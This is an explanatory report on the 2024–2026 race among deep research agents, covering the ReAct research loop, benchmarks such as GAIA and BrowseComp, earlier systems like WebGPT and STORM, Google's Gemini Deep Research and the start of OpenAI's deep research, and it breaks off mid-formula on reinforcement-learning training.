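# The race among deep research agents, 2024–2025

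## What a deep research agent is and what came before December 2024

A deep research agent is software that takes a question in ordinary language, searches and reads the web over many steps, and writes a report or answer with citations. A large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads the sources, chooses what to look for next, and writes the text. A run usually takes minutes. Typical jobs are market analyses and legal reviews that would take a person days.

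Google launched a product called Deep Research in December 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a stronger one in February 2025. Open-source projects, which publish their code, had their own versions within days, and the search start-up Perplexity and Elon Musk's AI company xAI followed within about two weeks. During 2025 Chinese developers added products and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. How impressive that speed is depends a good deal on how such an agent works and how much of it already existed.

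A plain chatbot answers from what its model learned in training. Before agents, the usual remedy was retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches a few documents that match the question and adds them to the model's input. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that the model in this arrangement passively consumes what it receives. If the documents don't answer the question, the model cannot search for others. In a deep research agent, the model directs the search itself.

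### The research loop

The agent starts by splitting the question into smaller ones, which form a plan. It searches the web for one of them, opens the promising results and extracts the relevant information. Then it checks what is still missing and changes the plan if, for example, two sources disagree or a page mentions a name that would make a better search term. It keeps searching until it has enough information or reaches a limit on time or steps, then writes an answer that cites the pages its claims came from.

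A language model on its own only produces text, so ordinary code has to do the searching. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a search, open a page or execute code. The surrounding software carries out the request, appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again (Yu, 2026, *Deep Research of Deep Research*).

The standard notation comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. Write *q* for the question, *r* for a thought, *a* for an action, *o* for the observation that comes back, and *y* for the final text. A run is then a sequence:

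*q*, *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *r*ₙ, *y*

At each step *t*, the model sees everything so far, the context *c*ₜ, and picks its next move according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives the probability of each possible move in that context. Earlier agents could pick only from a set *A* of tool actions. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. A thought *r*ₜ is a move in *L*. It does not affect anything outside the model or return an observation, and only lengthens the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *r*ₜ). Because later moves depend on the context, the model can use thoughts to plan and to change its plans. Every page the agent reads also lengthens the context, but a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, its context window.

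Here is an illustration of the loop, with made-up steps but a real test question. The question asks how many patients the US National Institutes of Health website lists as actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in people with acne, which ran from January to May 2018. The correct answer is 90.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the trial first. | Search the web for *H. pylori*, acne and 2018 | Mostly journal articles on acne and gut bacteria |
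| 2 | Articles may not give the registered figure. Try the NIH's trial registry. | Search the registry for both conditions | A short list of trials, one with matching dates |
| 3 | The question wants actual enrolment, which can differ from the planned number. | Open that entry | Actual enrolment: 90 |
| 4 | That settles it. | Finish with "90" and a link to the entry | None |

The plan changes at step 2. For a full report, the agent repeats the same cycle many more times and writes a much longer text.

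In 2022 the loop had mixed results on accuracy. Yao and colleagues let Google's PaLM model search for a Wikipedia entry, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, slightly below the 29.4% that PaLM managed by reasoning from memory. It did better at checking factual claims, with 60.9% right against 56.3%. The kinds of mistakes changed more. In a sample of runs that the team checked by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning from memory and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% came from bad reasoning, often repeating the same steps, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Builders of later agents spent much of their effort on those two faults.

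### Scaffold and trained model

A rival can copy a deep research agent's scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its steps in order and manages its memory. Most of a scaffold is prompts and fairly ordinary code. A good programmer can guess much of it by watching the product work, and can use it with whatever model is strongest at the time.

Scaffolds still matter. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) started from an open-source system that barely had a loop. The model wrote one query, the software opened the top result, and the model answered from that page. It got none of 60 hard web-search questions right. The researchers then had the model break each question into parts, search repeatedly with follow-up questions, and assemble its findings into a structured answer. The score rose to 10% (six questions) without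 any training.

A model trained for research is the harder part to copy. In end-to-end reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model whole research tasks and rewards good final results, so that the model learns its own search strategy. In *Agentic search*, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, contrasts this training with "traditional tool-orchestration approaches". The model's parameters store what it has learned about when to search, which tool to use and when to give up on a lead. Outsiders can see the resulting behaviour but don't have the tasks or rewards that produced it. To rebuild it, they need a strong model to start from, a large stock of research tasks with checkable answers, and the computing power to run the model through them repeatedly.

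Yao and colleagues also trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. With prompting alone, ReAct had been the worst of four methods at those sizes. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompted method at 62 billion, and the 62-billion model beat every prompted method at 540 billion. Training therefore made up for a roughly eightfold difference in size. *Agents Go Deep*, a news item on OpenAI's launch, notes that when the AI company Hugging Face tried to copy OpenAI's product in 24 hours, its attempt did not include the training.

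In practice, the model's contribution to a score is hard to separate from the scaffold's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports runs of 14 models in two scaffolds on the same 165 questions. In Hugging Face's scaffold, replacing OpenAI's small o4-mini with its GPT-5 raised the score from 55.8% to 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in that scaffold and 64.8% in the other, where the run cost well under half as much. The seven-point gain may not come from the scaffold, because the better run also used a higher reasoning setting, and that setting alone raised an earlier Claude model's score by almost eight points.

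### What the benchmarks measure

Those 165 questions come from GAIA, the test that developers of these agents cite most often in this report. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, each with one short answer that a program can check. Level 1 questions, such as the one about the acne trial, take at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions take several tools and five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can take any number of either. To answer one Level 3 question, an agent has to pick out the smaller-looking of two astronauts in a NASA photograph, identify that person's astronaut group, and find which member of the group had spent the least time in space and for how many minutes (White, 5,876). People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% in late 2023.

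The GAIA team withheld the answers to 300 questions and released the rest. Many developers report scores on the questions with public answers, which an agent with web access could in principle come across. Some use only a subset of those questions. *ReThinker* (2026) uses 103 text-only questions, of which 12 are at Level 3, so each Level 3 question changes the score for that level by about eight points.

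*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced HLE, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. It left out questions that leading models could already answer. The questions are designed to resist simple lookup, so HLE measures knowledge and reasoning at least as much as research skill. The models of the time scored low and were confident in their wrong answers.

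OpenAI's BrowseComp is the benchmark that most directly tests searching. According to Allabadi and colleagues, the writer of each of its 1,266 questions picked a person, place or thing, listed properties that together fit nothing else, and asked what it was. One question requires identifying a short-lived 1990s television series from only the backgrounds of three of its actors. Answers are quick to check but very hard to find. The writers kept a question only if another person could not solve it in ten minutes and existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's deep research, also failed.

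All three benchmarks grade a short answer. They don't measure whether a long report is well organised, complete and faithful to the pages it cites, which is what a customer pays for.

A system's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1 is the share of questions answered correctly when each attempt is scored separately. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) defines Pass@N as the probability that at least one of N independent attempts is right. If a system has probability *p* of solving a question on each attempt, its Pass@N is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so a 40% chance on one attempt becomes 78% with three. Users of the product don't get this benefit, because someone has to know which attempt was right.

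Majority voting avoids the problem by running the system many times and returning the most frequent answer. Yao and colleagues took 21 samples of PaLM's reasoning from memory on HotpotQA and voted, which raised the score from 29.4% to 33.4% but took 21 times the computation. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 40% of runs give the right answer and 50% agree on the same wrong one, voting will usually return the wrong answer, while a single run would be right 40% of the time. A voted score is not directly comparable to a rival's pass@1, which measures single runs.

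### What existed before Google's launch

OpenAI had trained a model to research the web three years earlier. For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues built a text-only browser that used Microsoft's Bing and had commands to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase and quote a passage. People answered questions using the browser, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Others compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team used their judgements to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

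In December 2021, WebGPT was already a primitive version of the harder half of a deep research agent, a model trained to browse and cite. Its answers were a paragraph long. It began each step with only a short summary of the earlier ones and did not write out its reasoning; Yao and colleagues liken it to their own system with the reasoning removed. Reinforcement learning helped less than picking the best of many tries. Allabadi and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not release WebGPT as an agent that others could reuse.

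The next wave of agents used scaffolds but no training. In the spring of 2023 many programmers were trying AutoGPT, an open-source agent that wrote its own to-do lists. Elovic recalls in *How we built GPT Researcher* that it usually got stuck in endless loops and almost never finished. His replacement, GPT Researcher, wrote an outline of research questions, ran a crawler for each one in parallel, summarised the relevant pages, and had GPT-4 write a report of at least 1,200 words with the sources listed at the end. An average run took about three minutes and, according to The Decoder's *GPT-Researcher is an AI agent for autonomous research*, drew on more than 20 web sources. The library record for Elovic's *gpt-researcher* (2023) dates the code repository to 12 May 2023, and Product Hunt's *GPT Researcher* (2023) lists the public launch on 13 July.

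To a user, this already worked like a deep research agent, taking a question and returning a cited report in a few minutes. But Elovic had prevented endless loops by removing the loop altogether, so the plan was fixed at the start and nothing the crawlers found could change it. His 100% reliability figure measures only whether the system finished the task, not whether the report was correct. He also expected bias to average out over enough websites, by the law of large numbers, but that is optimistic because websites copy so much from one another.

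In February 2024, *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM, a Stanford system with a more deliberate research process. The model used Wikipedia articles on related topics to identify the perspectives a good article should cover. For each perspective, it simulated an interview of up to five rounds, in which one copy of the model asked questions and another answered from web sources. STORM then used the interviews to produce an outline, which it expanded into a full article with citations. Removing the interviews hurt the outlines far more than removing the perspectives did, presumably because follow-up questions let the model react to what it has just learned.

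Experienced Wikipedia editors rated STORM's articles as well organised more often than those of a simpler retrieval system, by 25 percentage points. They also found that its articles repeated the slant of their sources and included made-up connections between unrelated facts. STORM used prompts to direct OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no further training. It took a topic as input, whereas a deep research agent takes a question, and it went through its stages in a fixed order. STORM later inspired GPT Researcher's long reports, according to the release notes in *github assafelovic/gpt-researcher v0.2.0*.

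Unlike both of these, Microsoft's *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, November 2024) could change its plan along the way. An "Orchestrator" directed four helpers, which operated a web browser, read files, wrote code and ran it. The Orchestrator kept a written list of known facts, facts to look up and educated guesses. After every step it checked whether the task was complete, whether the team was going in circles and whether it was making progress. Once the count of stalled steps went above two, it stopped, worked out what had gone wrong and wrote a new plan. This directly addressed the looping that had made AutoGPT fail and had also been a problem for ReAct. Magentic-One completed 38% of GAIA, and its code was open. However, it was designed to return answers to tasks rather than write long cited reports. Like STORM, it ran on models that had not been trained for the job.

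Meanwhile, start-ups were selling products that did part of what a deep research agent does. By January 2024 You.com, a small search company, had a Research Mode that produced reports with extensive citations, according to VentureBeat. Perplexity's Pro Search began chaining several searches on 3 July 2024, according to Android Authority's *Google rival Perplexity unveils enhanced Pro Search with multi-step reasoning* (2024). According to LangChain's *An AI answer engine that lets you handle complex query searches*, Pro Search wrote a plan, ran the searches for each step in turn, passed the results on to the next step, and then returned an answer.

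Before Google's deep research product, the closest Western equivalent came from You.com on 12 November 2024. In *Inside the First Advanced Research & Reasoning System for LLMs* (2024), the company described an agent that analysed up to 200 sources per query and built on an earlier one that already wrote cited reports. These claims, including the "first" in the title, are the vendor's own. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research*, Xu and Peng (2025) class You.com among earlier attempts that lacked the end-to-end capabilities of true deep research systems, and they exclude STORM for the same reason. That seems fair for the January Research Mode but perhaps a little harsh for the November system.

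The Chinese candidate is Kimi's Explorer edition, which Moonshot AI released on 11 October 2024, two months before Google's launch. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Releases Kimi Explorer Edition* reports the company's claims that Explorer planned a strategy, searched on a large scale, then reflected on the results and filled the gaps, and that it could read 500 pages in a single search. The old limit was 50 pages, according to Jiang's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*. Moonshot later said that Explorer also traced its sources.

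Kimi Explorer was an early deep research agent if a cited answer is enough to qualify, but not if the product has to write a long report. It is also unclear how much Explorer planned for itself. Moonshot promised autonomous strategic planning at launch, but its later page lists autonomous planning as something Explorer's successor added. According to the same page, the successor also used end-to-end reinforcement learning. Explorer was probably a large and capable scaffold.

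### Launches from December 2024 to the end of 2025

Xu and Peng date the launches of Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic to the month.

- **December 2024:** Google launches Deep Research in its Gemini assistant.
- **February 2025:** OpenAI launches deep research in ChatGPT, using its o3 reasoning model, a type of model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.
- **February 2025:** Hugging Face publishes its open-source Open Deep Research after a 24-hour effort.
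- **February 2025:** Perplexity launches its own Deep Research, free to use.
- **February 2025:** xAI launches DeepSearch with its Grok 3 model.
- **February 2025:** You.com launches ARI, which by its own account, given to VentureBeat, processes more than 400 sources at once.
- **March 2025:** The Chinese start-up behind Manus launches it as a general agent that also does web research.
- **March 2025:** Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, launches AutoGLM Rumination.
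- **April 2025:** Anthropic launches Research in its Claude assistant.
- **June 2025:** Moonshot AI launches Kimi-Researcher.
- **September 2025:** Alibaba releases Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model for research tasks.
- **November 2025:** Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model that can search and browse.

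## Google's Gemini Deep Research, December 2024

Google demonstrated its deep research agent four months before customers could use it. At the end of the Pixel 9 launch event on 13 August 2024, senior vice-president Rick Osterloh asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to research what he would need to do to open a sidewalk café in Seattle. Gemini drew up a plan for him to approve, then searched the web and produced a Google Doc on permits and outdoor seating rules, with links to its sources.

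Android Authority's *Google wants to take research out of your hands with Gemini* (2024) calls the feature "Research with Gemini", but Google was already using the name "Deep Research" on social media, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Gemini To Gain 'Deep Research' Feature*. In the social media post, Google promised the feature within weeks. Osterloh correctly said it would arrive within months, in remarks reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gemini Research* (2024).

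Google launched Deep Research on 11 December 2024 for subscribers to Gemini Advanced, which cost $20 a month. At launch it was available only in English, on desktop and mobile browsers, according to Citron's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (2024). By 20 December subscribers could use it in more than 45 languages and 150 countries, according to an update to Li's *Gemini Advanced rolls out 'Deep Research' as first agentic feature* (2024).

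Aarush Selvan, the product manager, and Mukund Sridhar, the technical lead, described the idea's origin in a 2025 talk, *How Deep Research Works*. Research and learning were among the most common uses of Gemini, but on hard questions it tended to explain how to find an answer instead of finding one. Their stock example was how to get an athletic scholarship for shot put. Gemini would recommend talking to coaches, finding out how far to throw and keeping up good grades, but they wanted to know the specific grades and distance required.

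The team let the model browse for as long as it needed, up to about five minutes. Beyond that, Selvan said, "we don't have the chips". Even five minutes was unusual for Google, where making a product faster had always made its users happier. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025), the team recalled that they had also built a 15-minute version, but shipped the shorter one because they expected users to give up after ten minutes. But users tolerated the wait. The investor Jason Calacanis asked whether the answer was really ready in ten seconds and the rest of the wait was for show. Other users tried to push the on-screen count of websites as high as they could, and some got it into the thousands.

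### How a run works

Gemini first splits the question into steps and shows them to the user as a plan. The team preferred this to asking follow-up questions, since people new to a subject often don't know what to ask for but can learn something about it from a draft plan. In early tests nobody edited the plan, so the team added an edit button, but most users still pressed start without editing.

The model then works out which steps it can pursue at the same time and which depend on earlier results. The first version had two main tools, one for searching and one for going deeper into a particular page. It usually searched on every part of the plan first, then focused on points where the sources were incomplete or disagreed. For example, the team liked to ask how milk and meat regulations differ between the United States and Europe. After finding the European rules on certain additives, the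 model might check how the US Food and Drug Administration treated the same ones. GPT Researcher's fixed outline did not allow this kind of follow-up.

Much of the difficulty is in detecting what a page leaves out. A search for the best roller coaster for children may return a general top-ten list that doesn't mention children, and the model has to detect that the question is still unanswered. Finding the price of a scuba certificate may require one page for the course structure and another for the dive centre's fees. The model may also have to determine whether two pages that seem to mention the same company actually do.

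When the model judges that it has enough information, it outlines a report, drafts it, criticises the draft and revises it. The report appears in a panel beside the chat so that users can ask for changes as they read. The team took this layout from Anthropic's Artifacts feature. Google lists every page the model read as well as the pages cited in the report.

Deep Research ran on a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that its team had customized through post-training, which means further training of a finished model for a particular job. Asked whether an outsider could build the same thing with Google's public models, the team told Latent Space that it had no special access but did a lot of its own post-training. Google's agent was therefore more than a scaffold from the beginning. The team wanted a model that could plan step by step on any topic. Teaching it separately for each type of question would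 have taken far too much data, and too much post-training of any kind risked damaging what the model already knew. Because of the custom training, the team couldn't simply switch to a better model when one came out. Google announced Gemini 2.0 on the day Deep Research launched, but the agent stayed on 1.5 for another three months.

### Memory and failures

Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of one million tokens, enough for hundreds of web pages. Everything the model read for a report stayed there, so it could answer many follow-up questions without searching again. Because the window would eventually fill up, the team's rule of thumb was to keep recent research there in full and store only selected notes from older tasks, perhaps ten tasks back, which the model could look up through retrieval-augmented generation.

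Sridhar's team avoided retrieval where it could because of how retrieval usually works. The software turns the query and each stored passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and ranks the passages by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

This works well for a query about one thing, but less well for a query with several conditions. If someone searches for a dairy rule that applies in Europe, has no American equivalent and changed recently, the software has to combine all three conditions into a single *q*. A passage that meets one condition very well may then rank above a passage that meets all three. A model with the whole text in its context window can check each condition separately.

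Long runs also fail more often. If a run makes 100 calls to models and web services, and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes a task manager that keeps a shared record of progress for the model that plans and the models that carry out the steps. After a failure, the system retries only the failed part instead of restarting the whole run. The task manager also lets users turn off their computers and get a notification when the report is ready.

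Rivals could copy most of this, but not Google's search engine. Selvan said Deep Research used some of the same signals as Google Search to judge which sites were authoritative, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here*. The tool could not get past paywalls or logins and did not look at images. Osterloh had promised "multimodal reasoning" in August, but in early 2025 the team still described a system that took in text and produced text.

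### What Google disclosed

Google published no benchmark score for Deep Research at launch. Citron's post names the underlying model, gives the size of its context window and describes the steps of a run. It doesn't mention any safety testing of the feature or link to a system card, the safety report that developers often publish with a new model. Google's later account of how the team built the product has no scores or safety results either. Neither account describes the training data or mentions whether the first version used reinforcement learning.

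Google made only one measurable claim for Deep Research at launch, which was that it saved hours. In a footnote, Google explained that it had compared the time a report took with the estimated time to read everything the agent had browsed. This comparison favors the agent, since a person doing the same research would skim or skip most of those pages.

Google tested the product internally. The team sorted research questions by the kind of work they required instead of by subject. The questions ranged from broad, shallow searches, such as finding every summer camp that offers both soccer and tennis, to deep investigations of one narrow topic. Some combined several kinds of work, such as planning a wedding in Lisbon, including its venues and caterers. For each new version of the model, software measured things like the length of the plan and the number of search rounds so that the team could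 spot sudden changes, which might be improvements or regressions. People then judged whether the reports were complete and whether the sources supported them.

The team told Latent Space that it avoided public benchmarks because their questions were unlike anything users asked. One member parodied them with a question about who the president's nephew was on the day Kobe Bryant joined the NBA. The other said that doing well on Humanity's Last Exam wouldn't make a system a great researcher. The criticism is fair, but Google also had human ratings of full reports that it could have published.

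### Reception before February 2025

People who tried Deep Research in December were often impressed. Steve Hargadon, who runs workshops for educators, put "honestly, wow" in the title of his post the day after launch and added an hour-long recording about the feature to his next workshop. The policy writer Dean Ball called Deep Research "unbelievable" after it pulled information from about 100 websites.

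Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Ball in his review *The Second Gemini*, was less happy with it. When he asked a precise question, he got a generic report on a related subject, and challenging its mistakes mostly didn't help. He advised using it when you wanted a general report anyway, or giving the report to another chatbot to pick out the relevant part. Selvan had set similar expectations before the launch. In Tom's Guide's *I just saw the future of the web*, he calls the product a "hungry analyst", not a PhD assistant.

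The enthusiasm didn't spread very far. On 18 December, the Everyday AI Podcast's *Google Gemini Deep Research* (2024) introduced the agent as the best new AI tool "you're not using yet". OpenAI's own agent, launched in February under the same name, drew a much louder reaction. The two even got mixed up. In Latent Space's notes for its interview with the Google team, a list of praise for OpenAI's agent begins with Calacanis calling Deep Research "the best public-facing AI product Google has ever released".

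Part of the reason is how Google launched it. Deep Research came out on the same day as Gemini 2.0, and Android Authority's *Gemini's latest tool promises to turn hours of research into mere minutes* (2024) opens with the new model even though the article is about Deep Research. Two months later, subscribers had to scroll past four newer models in a menu to find it. One of the Latent Space hosts told the team that OpenAI had "easily" beaten them on marketing, and he blamed the lack of benchmark scores. Without scores, reporters and rivals had no figure to repeat, and nobody could say by how much Google's agent beat an ordinary chatbot. Price doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI's agent was at first available only on a plan that cost ten times as much.

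OpenAI's product was also better. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* compares the two on one question about federated social networks. Google's report was about 2,000 words and "shallower in every way", with many of the same basic ideas but little on the trade-offs. The article attributes this to Google's use of a standard language model, where OpenAI used a reasoning model. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argues similarly in One Useful Thing's *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research* that OpenAI's product mattered because it combined reasoning models and agents, while Google's launch version was only an agent.

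Axios' *ChatGPT's Deep Research is a promising intern* (2025) tested both products more broadly, with a range of prompts over several days, and found a smaller gap. The two made similar points overall, though OpenAI's often gave more detail, and both were better at summarising conventional wisdom than at finding new approaches. They probably differed more in the attention they received than in quality.

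### Whether Google pioneered the category

Google has claimed since March 2025 that it "pioneered" a new product category with Deep Research. Among independent writers, Appleton, in *The One Where Everyone Builds Deep Research*, credits Gemini with the first feature of that name, and Latent Space introduced Selvan and Sridhar as the originators of the category. SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, notes that Google came before OpenAI but says the first such project was probably Stanford's STORM.

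STORM is a doubtful candidate because its stages are fixed. You.com's agent of November 2024 is a stronger one, and Kimi's Explorer edition was out in October. Google had demonstrated its agent on stage in August, before either of them, but that doesn't establish that the product worked. Google was the first of the largest AI companies to sell the complete package, and it gave the category its name, but its claim doesn't hold if it means that nobody had built such a thing before. The name was a late choice, according to Selvan, who was glad they had dropped their previous favourite, "Gemini Deep Dive".

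Google also shaped much of how these products look. The team told Latent Space that it had seen some of its design choices reappear in rival products, including the plan shown in advance, the running list of websites and the report beside the chat. It didn't seem to mind, and it had itself borrowed the side panel from Anthropic.

### Upgrades from March 2025

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Results Google published |
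|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, specially trained | Subscribers | None |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Everyone, a few times a month | None |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Subscribers | Google's raters preferred its reports by more than 2 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Developers | HLE 46.4%, BrowseComp 59.2%, DeepSearchQA 66.1% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Deep Research Max) | Paying developers | HLE 54.6%, DeepSearchQA 93.3% |

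Google moved Deep Research to a reasoning model on 13 March 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI's launch. Citron (2025), in *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost*, promised more detailed reports and announced that people could use the feature without paying. Perplexity had offered its version for free since February. Google could do the same because the new model, from its smaller "Flash" line, needed less computing power. Gemini also began to display its reasoning during a run. Neowin's *Google expands Gemini with improved AI, Deep Research, and personalization* describes this as following the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

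The team had already hinted at this in the February interview, so it was not simply a reply to OpenAI. In that interview, the team said it expected reasoning models to be better at criticising their own intermediate steps. It also saw a risk that a model able to work out more for itself might rely on its memory when it should search. Users have little reason to trust an interest rate figure without a link to an official source.

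The April version came with Google's first published comparison. According to Google's *Deep Research is now available on Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental*, raters preferred its reports to those of "other leading deep research providers", and the accompanying chart shows OpenAI. Raters judged the reports partly on how well they followed instructions and how comprehensive they were, according to 9to5Google's *Deep Research powered by Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) now available*. If the result is right, Google had gone from clearly behind to clearly ahead in about two months. But Google ran the test itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of reports or the questions. In May, users became able to upload PDFs and images, according to Google's *The latest updates for Deep Research in Gemini* (2025).

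The largest change came on 11 December 2025, exactly a year after the launch. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) announced that Google had rebuilt the agent on Gemini 3 Pro and that outside developers could put it into their own software. They credited its accuracy to "scaling multi-step reinforcement learning for search", the kind of training that OpenAI had emphasised in February.

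Google also published benchmark scores, with Humanity's Last Exam first. It had evidently changed its mind about the value of that test, or at least about the value of publicizing its scores. It also released its own benchmark, DeepSearchQA, with 900 tasks in 17 fields. Each task requires a chain of steps and a complete list of answers. The score reflects both precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the agent found). An agent can't do well by stopping at the first plausible answer, which makes the test closer to real research than most.

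OpenAI released GPT-5.2, code-named Garlic, on the same day. ARY News' *Google unveils Gemini Deep Research agent to rival OpenAI's 'Garlic'* (2025) notes that the release made Google's comparisons out of date almost at once. Google's lead had been narrow even against OpenAI's older GPT-5 Pro, and Google was slightly behind on BrowseComp. The article suggests that Google chose the date to share the attention with OpenAI.

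On 21 April 2026, Google replaced that agent with two, announced in *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026). The standard version is faster and cheaper, while Max uses more computing time on each report and suits jobs that can run overnight. Both can draw charts and search a company's private data alongside the web. The release also let developers review and change the plan before a run, which ordinary Gemini users had been able to do since 2024.

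Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave Max's scores in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Two New Updates To Gemini AI Search* (2026). On DeepSearchQA, the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score had shrunk by four-fifths in four months, though some of that may come from the extra computing time. The comparison with rivals is weaker. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* points out that Google compared its agents with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 rather than OpenAI's deep research agent, and apparently left out GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model for search.

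By late 2026 Google's general-purpose models were also handling long tasks. According to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, can work in the background through more than 40 outside apps, and users choose between an ordinary chat and a task the model carries out alone. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 10 November. Deep Research remains available to developers as a separate agent, in the two versions from April, but the menu in Google's *Release notes* now lists it alongside a general agent called Antigravity and instructions for building custom agents.

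## OpenAI's deep research, February 2025

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, 53 days after Google's launch. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's then-unreleased o3 reasoning model, further trained for browsing and data analysis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), a run took 5 to 30 minutes and could draw on hundreds of sources. Runs of Google's agent had ended after about five minutes.

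At first only Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use deep research. They got up to 100 queries a month, or $2 a query for anyone who used them all. OpenAI said the product needed a lot of computing power. Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait until 5 February.

OpenAI's agent began by asking the user questions, whereas Google's began by showing a plan. Isa Fulford, one of the two research leads on OpenAI's agent, explained the questions in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, an interview from about three weeks after the launch. Fulford said that the model did best with a detailed request and that people rarely put everything they want into their first message. Some users also had o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, help them write the request.

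### How the project began

In the interview, Fulford said the project started "maybe around a year ago", which means early 2024. She gave the same estimate a month later in a talk with Edward Sun, the other research lead, which OpenAI (2025) published on its user forum. Google did not demonstrate its agent until August 2024, so Google's product can't have prompted the project.

OpenAI was then having success with its first reasoning models, which it trained mostly on mathematics, science and coding. Fulford and her colleague Yash Patil wondered whether the same training would work on tasks that more people do in their jobs. They built a demo with an engineer, Thomas Dimson. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, an AI-written summary of another of Fulford's talks, they built it by prompting existing models and trained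 nothing new until colleagues were convinced. They started with browsing because so many jobs involve online research and an agent that only reads can do less damage than one that acts.

Fulford also said she had been using the model "for months", so OpenAI probably had a working version by around the time of Google's launch. Neither she nor Josh Tobin, who joined the project later and was in the same interview, named Google as an influence. By then Perplexity had a product called Deep Research too, and Tobin joked that there was "not a lot of naming creativity in this field". Google's launch may have affected OpenAI's choice of name or date, but neither Fulford nor Tobin explained those choices.

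Fulford recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that only three or four researchers worked on deep research for most of the project. The launch post credits far more people because it includes the safety and deployment staff and everyone who contributed to o3. The core researchers include Shunyu Yao, the lead author of ReAct, whose loop of thoughts, actions and observations these agents follow.

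### Training on whole tasks

Before he rejoined OpenAI in 2024, Tobin tried to build agents at a start-up in what he called the usual way. A programmer draws a graph of operations, with a language model at some of the nodes. The model can make a choice at its node, but a person has decided the overall order of the steps. Tobin found that this approach produced prototypes quickly, but they failed in real use.

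He gave Sequoia Capital two reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation the agent will meet, so the graph always lacks a branch the agent needs. The model at each node has also been trained only on decisions similar to the one it has to make. He proposed training the model directly on the finished job instead, since in machine learning "you get what you optimize for".

OpenAI gave the model a simplified, text-based browser in which it could search, click links and scroll. It also gave the model a tool for running Python code, in a closed environment without internet access, to do calculations and make charts. OpenAI then trained the model on research tasks it had written for that purpose. Some had a single correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good report should contain. Another reasoning model graded both kinds, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research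 System Card* (2025).

Sun described one of the easier training tasks, which was to find a paper published at a leading language-processing conference between 2018 and 2023. The first two authors had to be from Google Research, the third from New York University, and the last from both Google Research and Brown University. To solve it, the model might write a program to collect six years of papers, extract the authors' names, and look up where each person worked at the time.

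In the notation of the research loop, π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) is the probability of move *a*ₜ in context *c*ₜ. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the average reward *R* for its finished answers. OpenAI has not disclosed its exact method, but the simplest version of this kind of training changes the parameters in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) Σₜ ∇θ log π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

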